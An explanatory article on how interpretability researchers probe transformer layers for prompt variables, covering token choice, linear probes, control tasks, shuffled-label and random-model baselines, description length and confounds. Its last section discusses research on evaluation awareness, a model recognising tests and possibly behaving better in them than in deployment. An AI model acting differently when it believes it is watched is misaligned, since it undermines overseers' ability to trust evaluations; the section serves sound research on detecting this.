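# How researchers find which prompt variables each layer of a transformer represents

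## What does it mean for a layer to represent a prompt variable?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It does this through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which produces long lists of numbers. Nobody designed these numbers by hand, so interpretability researchers try to work out what they encode. One approach is to ask which differences between prompts, such as topic, format, language or requested persona, show up inside the model, and at which layer. A *prompt variable* is any property that differs between prompts and has a value for each of them.

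Take twelve prompts that vary in two ways, topic and format. Every topic occurs with every format, three times.

| | Multiple choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Prompts 1–3, such as "Which of these makes a contract void?" with options A to D | Prompts 4–6, such as "What makes a contract void?" |
| **Cooking** | Prompts 7–9, such as "Which of these makes bread rise?" with options A to D | Prompts 10–12, such as "What makes bread rise?" |

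Twelve prompts are few enough to keep track of, but real studies use far more. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran almost 40,000 place names through Meta's Llama-2 models to find out whether the models encode where those places are.

### From a prompt to a vector

The model first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a learned table, the embedding matrix, and gets a vector of *d* numbers. In LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, *d* is 4,096. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position. Every layer then adds its output to the residual stream.

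A layer has two parts. Its attention block brings in information from other positions, and its feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update at layer *l* like this:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attention}(x^{l})$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

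An *activation* is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token position. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the activation at a given depth is the token's embedding plus everything the layers have added at that position so far. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) define the vectors they study this way in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the update at position *i* takes only positions 1 to *i* as input (*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, 2025). The first token's activation therefore can't contain information about the rest of the prompt, while the last token's can draw on all of it.

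Authors number layers differently. In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), layer 0 is the embedding before any attention. Sadeghi and Becker also count from 0, but their layer 0 is the output of the first full layer, so their layer 14 would be layer 15 in the other paper's numbering.

### Which token stands for the prompt?

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes one run of the model as yielding an array of layers × tokens × *d* numbers. Prompts have different numbers of tokens, so their arrays differ in size. Researchers therefore usually reduce each prompt to a single vector per layer and stack the vectors as rows, which gives one *N*-by-*d* matrix per layer for *N* prompts. The twelve prompts, run through the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B, give 32 matrices of 12 rows and 4,096 columns. Probes, clustering and projections all start from matrices like these, so what researchers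 can find with these methods depends on how they reduced each prompt's tokens to one vector.

Researchers usually read activations at the last token, because only there has the model had access to the whole prompt. The results depend on what that token is. If all twelve prompts end with "Answer:", the last token is always the same colon, so its row in the embedding matrix contains no information about topic or format. Anything that becomes readable at a later layer must have arrived through attention. If the prompts instead end where the question ends, the free-form ones end in a question mark and the multiple-choice ones in the text of option D, so the format is readable from punctuation alone before the first layer. GPT-2, an older model, also adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding. Because multiple-choice prompts are longer, their last tokens get different position vectors,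 which can also reveal the format before the first layer.

A researcher can also pick one token for its meaning. Gurnee and Tegmark used the last token of each place name, so every row of their data refers to the same kind of thing. *World Properties without World Models* reports that the tokenizer of Pythia-2.8B, another open model, splits 97% of such names into more than one token, with a median of three. The embedding at the last token therefore usually covers only the end of the name, and attention has to combine it with the earlier tokens in later layers to represent the place. This choice misses whatever the model stores at other tokens. For news headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the date better from a full stop added after the headline than from the headline's last token. They suspect that the model stores a summary of a sentence at its full stop.

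The third option is to average over all *T* tokens:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes a trade-off in averaging over tokens, which keeps signals from the middle of a prompt but dilutes those that only a few tokens carry. The average also includes the first token, whose activation can be unusually large. ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* reports that it was far larger than the others in the middle layers of both GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. If every prompt opens with the same start marker, this large vector is identical for all prompts, but averaging divides it by the number of tokens, *T*, so it contributes less to the average for long prompts than for short ones. Averages could therefore separate multiple-choice from free-form prompts by length alone, unless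 the researcher leaves the first token out.

Comparisons of these choices have not shown that one is best overall. Sadeghi and Becker tried to tell true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). For truthfulness, using the last token gave an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.969, and averaging across tokens lowered it by 0.007 to 0.016. For sentiment, averaging scored slightly higher in all three models, though none of those gains was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. They guess that sentiment is spread over a whole review.

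The choice of tokens can also change where in the model a variable seems to appear. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used probes to separate rhetorical from sincere questions. With the simplest probe, averaging over tokens and using only the last token worked about equally well in early layers, with an AUROC of roughly 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers, the last token reached about 0.8 and generally beat the average. So the shape of a *layer profile*, the curve of such a score across the layers, depends on which tokens the probe uses.

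*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes using the average over a response's tokens were the most robust on data unlike the training data. Probes using only the last response token did about as well on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data they were no more robust than probes using a random response token. These results are for response tokens, and prompt tokens may behave differently. Even so, a claim such as "layer 14 represents format" is incomplete unless it specifies the token.

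### Three claims in one word

Machine-learning papers often call any activation a "representation". Harding observes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that this usage is thinner than the one philosophers of cognitive science have in mind. It makes no claim about any particular variable. Saying that a layer represents *format* claims more, but the sentence is also incomplete because people use it to make at least three different claims.

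One claim is that format is *decodable*, meaning that a stated kind of probe can predict it from the activations on prompts not used in training. Researchers test this claim with probes, which are small classifiers or regressions trained on activations while the model stays fixed. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predicted the coordinates of places from Llama-2-70B's activations with an *R*² of 0.911, where 1 would be perfect. They warn that this does not show that the model uses the coordinates. It may not even show that the model encodes coordinates as such. If the activations merely recorded which country a place is in, a probe could learn a latitude for each country and still do well. When Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole countries from the probe's training, its error on places in those countries rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. That is a much larger error, but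 still much smaller than we would expect if the probe had only learned a location for each country.

A different claim is that format *shapes the geometry* of the activations. This can mean that prompts of one format lie close together and apart from the rest, or that differences in format lie along the directions in which the activations vary most. Researchers can test for such groups in the full space by clustering the activations without labels. They can also project the activations onto two dimensions for viewing, but this shows only the structure that remains in those two dimensions.

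A variable can be perfectly decodable even if it accounts for little of the variance in a layer's activations. Suppose that the twelve activations at some layer differ along only two directions. Multiple-choice prompts sit at +5 and free-form prompts at −5 on the first, while law prompts sit at +1 and cooking prompts at −1 on the second. If we ignore the slight scatter among the three prompts that share a format and topic, the variance is 25 along the format direction and 1 along the topic direction. Format therefore accounts for 25/26 of the total, or about 96%, and topic for about 4%. A linear probe can decode both variables without error, but a clustering algorithm set to find two groups separates the prompts by format. A researcher who relied on clustering alone would conclude that the layer does not represent topic.

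Trained networks behave like this too. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same input, one simple and one highly nonlinear, and answered both perfectly on new data. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. Only the simple feature formed clear clusters along the leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance). They report similar biases in transformers. Variance is thus a poor guide to how much a variable matters to the computation. It is still worth measuring, and *Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues for running the probe backwards, predicting the activations from the property. In the example above, a backwards probe would show that topic predicts very little about where a prompt's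 activations lie, even though it is perfectly decodable.

The strongest claim is that the model *uses* the format information in that layer to produce its output. Researchers test this with interventions, changing activations during a run and observing the effect on the output. In the example, a researcher could take a free-form prompt, shift its activation by 10 units from the free-form side to the multiple-choice side, and see whether the model starts its answer with a letter. If nothing changes, the format was readable at that position, but this test gives no evidence that the model used it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information that the model could use.

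Even when a model responds to such a push, the best direction for reading a variable may not be the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two directions for truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in three models, and found that they differed in 59 of 60 cases.

A model can also use a variable that is hard to decode from its activations. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate state contains the information the computation needs, but a linear probe would find none of it. Homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for many practical purposes, so there is no reason to suspect that language models use it, but the example shows that a model may use a variable even when a probe fails to find it.

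### A working criterion

Lampinen and colleagues use a pragmatic criterion, citing Cao (2022). A pattern of activity represents something to the extent that an observer can reliably decode it from the pattern *and* intervening on the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. The criterion does not depend on geometry, so a variable that accounts for 5% of the variance can meet it as well as one that accounts for 50%.

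Philosophers disagree about how much representation requires. Harding requires that an activation carry information about its input, that the model use this information, and that the activation be able to *mis*represent the input. For example, the activation for a multiple-choice prompt might land on the free-form side, so that the model writes an essay. The third condition is useful because it ties representation to the explanation of errors, and researchers can test it by moving the stray activation back and checking whether the answer improves. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this condition as unnecessary for deciding whether something is a representation at all. It also objects that Harding always judges representation relative to a task, which makes findings less general. That is a real drawback, but it looks hard to avoid for prompt variables. A model may rely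 on format when it answers an exam question but not when it translates the same question into French, so an intervention during the first task is no evidence about the second.

Lampinen and colleagues themselves point out a limit of the pragmatic criterion. Researchers intervene on features they have already found, usually with regression, clustering or principal components, so they don't test the features those tools miss. A strong intervention can also mask other features that contribute to the same behaviour, making one mechanism look like the only one. Someone who decoded topic and format from the twelve prompts, and confirmed both by intervention, would still not know whether the model also represents prompt length.

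## How does a probe test whether a known variable is encoded?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's layers encode the format of a prompt. She labels each prompt with its format, runs the prompts through the model, and saves one activation per prompt at every layer. Then she trains a separate probe on each layer's activations to predict the format, and scores it on held-out prompts. Plotting the scores against depth gives the layer profile.

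The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a linear classifier to every layer of image-recognition networks. The paper compares probes to thermometers because a probe measures one place without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error in naming the object fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output, with only one tiny rise along the way. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) credits two 2016 language papers, by Ettinger and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, with introducing the method independently.

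### Three ways to fit a linear probe

Let *h* be the activation of one prompt at one layer, and let *y* be the prompt's label, 1 for multiple choice and 0 for free-form. A linear probe multiplies each of the *d* numbers in *h* by a weight and adds up the results. Common linear probes differ in how they choose the weights *w*.

*Logistic regression* turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

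It chooses *w* and the offset *b* to minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The second penalises large weights, with a strength λ that the researcher sets. For variables with more than two values, such as language, Alain and Bengio's version uses one row of weights to score each value, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

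*Difference of means* needs no optimisation. The weights are the average activation of the multiple-choice prompts minus that of the free-form prompts, and the threshold lies halfway between the two averages:

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \text{predict multiple choice if } w \cdot h > w \cdot \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_0}{2}$$

Difference of means is quick to compute and hard to overfit, but it ignores how the activations scatter around their averages. Suppose one coordinate of *h* contains the format signal plus a lot of noise, and another contains the same noise alone. The averages differ only in the first coordinate, so difference of means uses only that coordinate, including its noise. Logistic regression can learn to subtract the second coordinate from the first, which removes the noise and leaves the format signal.

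*Ridge regression* handles numerical variables, such as the latitude of a place or the year of an event. It minimises squared error with the same kind of penalty:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

If *H* is the matrix of activations and both *H* and *y* have had their means subtracted, the solution is $w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y$. Researchers usually report *R*², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean of *y*.

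The raw weighted sum is hard to compare between layers or models because activations differ in scale. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In one experiment, the average toxicity score was 102.52 at layer 22 of Gemma and 0.43 at layer 14 of Llama, a gap they attribute to scale. Scale doesn't cause this problem for accuracy or AUROC, but it does affect the penalty, because activations on a larger scale need smaller weights and the same λ then restricts the probe less. Choosing λ separately for each layer is therefore safer.

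### Why training accuracy proves nothing

A linear probe on LLaMA-7B has 4,096 weights. With 1,000 training prompts, requiring $w \cdot h_i$ to equal +1 for every multiple-choice prompt and −1 for every free-form one gives 1,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. If no activation vector is a linear combination of the others, these equations have a solution for any choice of signs, so the probe could fit labels from a coin toss just as well. With a weak enough regularization penalty, the probe will therefore reach 100% training accuracy whether or not the layer encodes format.

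Even with 8,000 prompts, a linear probe can perfectly separate about 98% of random two-way labellings of such activations. The share falls to half only at 8,194 prompts, which is twice the probe's 4,097 parameters (its weights and offset).

The score therefore has to come from new prompts. Researchers usually split the data into a training set for fitting, a validation set for choosing settings such as λ, and a test set for the final score. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) split their data 80%, 10% and 10% for probes on Meta's Llama 3 models. They also used five-fold cross-validation, which repeats the experiment five times, holding out a different part of the data each time, and averages the results.

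The test prompts also have to differ from the training prompts in more than format. Suppose a topic probe is trained on "What makes a contract void?" and tested on the multiple-choice version of the same question. The probe can succeed by recognising the question, without having found anything that law questions share. Keeping all versions of a question in either the training set or the test set prevents this. Gurnee and Tegmark took a strict version of this precaution by testing on withheld countries.

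### The price of picking the best layer

Papers often report the accuracy of the best layer. Take 200 test prompts, half in each format, and a probe that has learned nothing. Its expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. One such probe will rarely score 57%. But the best of 32 independent useless probes, one per layer, will on average land about two standard errors above chance, which is 57%. And if the researcher tests each layer at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false discovery is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or about 81%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so real probes are not independent and the inflation is usually smaller, though it is hard to say in advance by how much. The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on the validation set and report only that layer's test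 accuracy.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found voxels that "predicted" the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues produced the same effect with BERT, an older language model from Google, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and correlated each layer's leading principal components with the sentiment of the review. Several correlations reached *p* < 0.05, but they note that a standard correction for multiple tests would remove such results.

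*Shuffled labels* give a more general check. The researcher randomly reassigns the format labels among the prompts and reruns the entire procedure, including the choice of λ and of the best layer. Shuffling destroys any relation between label and prompt, so whatever accuracy remains is due to luck, unequal class sizes or the selection of layers. After *B* such reruns, with scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$, the *p*-value of the real score *T* is

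$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty reruns are enough for a *p*-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21. Each rerun also picks its best layer, so the test compares the original best-layer result with the best-layer results of the reruns, which accounts for the similarity between layers. In *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, Lin (2024) used shuffled labels as the baseline, though for a chosen layer. She gave GPT-2 prompts containing evidence about motion and colour and a cue for which to use, and compared the accuracy of decoding each of these variables with the accuracy for shuffled labels.

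If a probe is more accurate than one trained on shuffled labels, some relation between activations and format carries over to new prompts, but the comparison doesn't show which. It also doesn't reveal the problem with repeated questions, because two versions of one question usually get different random labels, so recognising the question doesn't help the probe trained on shuffled labels.

### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

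Hewitt and Liang's *control tasks* keep that kind of repetition in place. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe has to label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. A probe could do well by recognising individual words and memorising a tag for each. To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. The random tags have no grammatical pattern, so a probe can only predict them by recognising the word and recalling its tag. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

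$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over, with two layers on top of its word embeddings.

| Probe and activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
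| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

On layer 1, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it was far better at memorising random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the hidden layer raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting probe complexity at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

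Probes are slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, where they barely beat probes on an untrained network. Yet layer 2 clearly has the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from layer 2, so a probe there has to rely more on grammar. Two layers that differ by only half a point of accuracy in a layer profile can therefore differ more in how the probe gets its answers.

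Control tasks are still used for tagging, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which likewise assigns one random tag to each distinct word. They need some adaptation for prompt variables. A whole prompt seldom occurs twice, so if each prompt had its own random label, the probe would learn nothing it could apply to the test set. The random label has to belong to something that recurs, such as a question, a template or a source document. If the data contain 50 questions in 20 phrasings each, a control task for topic would give each question a random topic and keep it for all 20 phrasings. When phrasings of the same question appear in both the training and test sets, a high control score shows that the probe can recognise questions.

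*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to position. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so only position remains informative. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all 50 probes at the main layers beat this shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 and 0.263 respectively, so position alone can't explain their performance.

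Pimentel and colleagues (2020) criticise selectivity in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* because control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can produce a high control score. Its method, which probes a model by prompting it, scored 74.48% on random tags, although other tests had suggested that the method itself could learn very little. The model's activations identify the word, which is most of the information the control task requires.

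I take this to mean that selectivity depends on both the probe and the layer, as Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers suggests. Selectivity can rise just because a layer makes the memorised feature harder to read, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes a little too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

### Counting bits instead of errors

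Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits she needs. In the *online code*, she sends the first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, use its probabilities to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With *K* possible labels, *n* labels in the first block and *S* blocks in all, the total length is

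$$L = n \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{m \in \text{block } j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)}$$

where $q_{j-1}$ is the probability that the probe assigns after training on the first *j* − 1 blocks.

Without a probe, sending the format labels for 1,000 prompts in two formats takes 1,000 bits. At one layer, a probe trained on 100 prompts might give every later label a probability of 0.9. Each of those labels then takes $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15$ bits, and the total is about 237 bits, including one bit for each of the first 100 labels. At another layer, the probe might perform at chance until it has been trained on 500 prompts and then do equally well, for a total of about 576 bits. Both probes end up with the same accuracy, but format is much easier to learn from the layer with the smaller total.

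In Voita and Titov's experiments, description length was a clearer measure than accuracy. On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe scored higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), yet the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173. Accuracy was also too noisy to rank the two upper layers. Layer 1 scored higher with one random seed and layer 2 with another, while their description lengths, 96 and 115 kilobits, stayed well apart across seeds. The online code requires only training ordinary probes on growing subsets of the data. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description-length probes.

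### Was the variable already in the words?

A probe can pass all of these checks and still only detect something obvious from the prompt's wording. To test for this, researchers can run the same probe on a *randomly initialised* model, which has the same architecture but has learned nothing. Probes on such models do surprisingly well. Alain and Bengio found that the untrained layers of a small network for recognising handwritten digits reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2%. In Voita and Titov's tagging experiments with ELMo, a probe on the embeddings reached 91.3% accuracy. Adding random layers raised this to 95.7%, and trained layers to 97.8%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from mixing in neighbouring words with random weights.

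Méloux and colleagues turned this comparison into a significance test, using the formula above with random models in place of shuffled labels. They fitted probes for sentiment to every layer of BERT and of 100 random versions of it. Probes on every layer of the real BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly.

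The test measures how much training improved on random weights, so it does not show that most of BERT's layers lack this information. Even a random embedding matrix gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which vectors tend to appear in favourable reviews, and random layers preserve much of that information. The result also depends on which weights are randomised. Méloux and colleagues probed Pythia-160m, a small open model, for the coordinates of places, and compared it with a version that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in the layers above. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the gap was far larger than chance could explain. The model therefore does compute something about location, but a good part of what the probe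 reads comes from the place names.

A cheaper baseline is to fit the probe directly to the input embeddings and subtract its score from the layer's score. This can mislead when a layer gains some information and loses some. If both probes reach 80% but fail on different prompts, the difference is zero even though the layer has added something. Hewitt and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give the probe both vectors at once. With *B* for the baseline vector, *h* for the layer's activation and square brackets for joining two vectors into one, they compute

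$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

where Perf is the probe's performance. Both probes have access to the baseline, so the layer gets no credit for repeating what is already there.

When all prompts end with "Answer:", the last token's embedding is the same for every prompt, so a probe can't use it to tell them apart. With this embedding as the baseline, any success the probe has at a later layer counts as new information, even if attention has only copied the word "contract" from earlier in the prompt. The average embedding of all the prompt's tokens is a stricter baseline because it reflects which words occur and how often, though not their order.

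Simple features of the text can also serve as the baseline. McGovern and colleagues studied rhetorical parallelism in Augustine's Latin sermons, where neighbouring phrases repeat a structure. Their probes ranked candidate phrases by how parallel they were to a given phrase. With activations from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the best probe scored 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But a ranker that used only the distance between phrases in the text scored 0.9843, and adding the activations raised this to only 0.9845. Parallel phrases tend to be close together, so distance is a confound, and the probe's high score isn't evidence that the model represents parallelism itself.

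### If every layer contains the same information

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to probing. A layer's activations are a function of the prompt. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, computation can't add information about a variable. If *X* is the prompt, *Y* its format and $H^l$ the activations of all tokens at layer *l*, then

$$I(Y; H^l) \le I(Y; X)$$

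where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If no two prompts produce the same activations, nothing gets lost either, and all layers contain exactly as much information about format as the prompt does. A layer profile that rises from 60% to 95% then tells us only that the probes on early layers were too weak. With enough training data, a sufficiently powerful probe would succeed at every layer, and it would succeed on the raw text too.

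This argument applies only partly to probes that read just the last token, because the information at that token can grow with depth. It can never exceed the information in the prompt, however.

The more important reply is that probes measure how *easily* a variable can be extracted. Alain and Bengio had already discussed the data processing inequality and illustrated their answer with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person standing in front of the lion. On this view, the layers serve to put information into a convenient form.

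Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea precise. They fix a family of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, and define the *usable information* as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid H)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid H)$ is the lowest average number of bits per label that any predictor in the family $\mathcal{V}$ needs when given the activations, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest number without them. For two equally common formats, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is 1 bit. If the best linear probe needs 0.2 bits per label on new prompts, the layer has about 0.8 bits of linearly usable information about format. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function.

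Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Suppose an early layer contains two numbers, *a* and *b*, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the variable of interest is whether they are equal. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* helps to predict this, so the linearly usable information is 0. If a later layer adds the product *ab* as a third number, a linear probe can read the answer from it, and the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers. A rising layer profile can therefore reflect real computation, and the data processing inequality does not rule this out.

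The drawback is that every result now depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, so two studies that use different probes may disagree about a layer and both be correct. A decent argument for linear probes is that the model's own components start by applying linear maps to the residual stream. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, an attention head first multiplies the activations by its weight matrices. But feed-forward blocks then apply nonlinear functions, so the model isn't limited to what a linear probe can find. Hewitt and Liang saw a hint of nonlinear structure when they predicted which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. After tuning for selectivity, a probe with two hidden layers got 92.8% right, against 91.0% for the simplest probe.

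## How can correlated prompt variables be told apart?

If every law prompt in a data set is multiple-choice and every cooking prompt is free-form, a probe trained to predict the topic could score 100% using only the format. Testing it on held-out prompts of the same kind would not reveal this, because format predicts topic there too, and neither would a comparison with shuffled labels. Format is a *confound* here, a second variable that changes together with the one under study and could explain the result. Researchers mostly have to deal with confounds when they choose the prompts.

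### Being tested, or looking like a test

This problem has arisen in research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use (deployment). Evaluation awareness matters for safety because a model that recognises tests might behave better in them than elsewhere. Researchers commonly look for it by training a probe on benchmark questions and real chat messages. But benchmark questions often have a format, such as four lettered options, that chat messages rarely have.

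Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a set of prompts to separate the two variables:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as benchmark questions |
| **Casual format** | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogue | First user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats |

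The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113. Devbunova therefore sampled messages to match the questions' length distribution, which left 1,076 prompts in each group. The matching covers only these two groups, and the rewritten messages are slightly longer and the dialogue lines shorter.

The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 32 layers. One probe learned from the usual contrast, benchmark questions against chat messages. A second learned from all four groups, so that format no longer gave away the label. At layer 24, they classified these percentages of each group as evaluation:

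| Training prompts | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | Chat messages | Rewritten messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe relied on format in every group. Its 94.5% on rewritten messages is especially strong evidence of this because they ask for the same things as chat messages that the probe had learned to label as deployment. The figure barely changed between layer 8 and layer 31. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect, so the probe wasn't responding to formal language. Small artefacts did affect its classifications, however. When answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in were left in some of the first rewrites, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation.

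The 0% on dialogue lines is weaker evidence. Although MuTual is a benchmark, the first line of one of its dialogues is just something a person might say, and Devbunova calls this group a proxy. The prompts are labeled by source, which can't always be inferred from the text. This also complicates the 94.5%, because a user's question with four lettered options added looks like a test question, and a model could reasonably classify it as one. The result shows that the probe can't separate being tested from looking like a test. The model might still represent the difference, and Devbunova does not claim otherwise.

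### Did the second probe learn the source?

The second probe may not solve the problem, because each of the four groups has its own source. A linear probe on thousands of dimensions can separate four compact groups under any labelling, provided their centres don't all lie in one plane. It could therefore put the benchmarks and MuTual on one side, and ShareGPT and its rewrites on the other, without detecting anything about evaluation. The test would not reveal this, because Devbunova used a standard 80/20 split of the same four sources. Unless the split keeps related prompts together, it can also put a chat message in the training set and its rewrite in the test set, with the same label.

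Two of Devbunova's results suggest that source recognition played a part. The second probe classified every dialogue line as evaluation, although little in these lines suggests a test. It classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, as evaluation. Harmful requests can read like messages from real users, so classifying them as deployment might be reasonable from the text alone, but then the dialogue lines should count as deployment too. A probe that had learned to recognise its training sources would produce both results.

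An easy check would be to train a probe on a meaningless label, with the benchmark questions and unmodified chat messages in one class and the dialogue lines and rewritten messages in the other. This grouping matches neither context nor format. If the probe learns it just as well, high accuracy on the four groups shows only that the sources are distinguishable.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's prompts to test whether models' own answers distinguish evaluation from deployment. In 32 runs with different models and settings, the best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on the crossed prompts, which is no better than guessing. It correctly classified more than 90% of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the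 deployment prompts in the same format. So its answers follow format, much as the first probe's output did. Either the model contains information about context that it does not use when asked, or the second probe detects something other than context.

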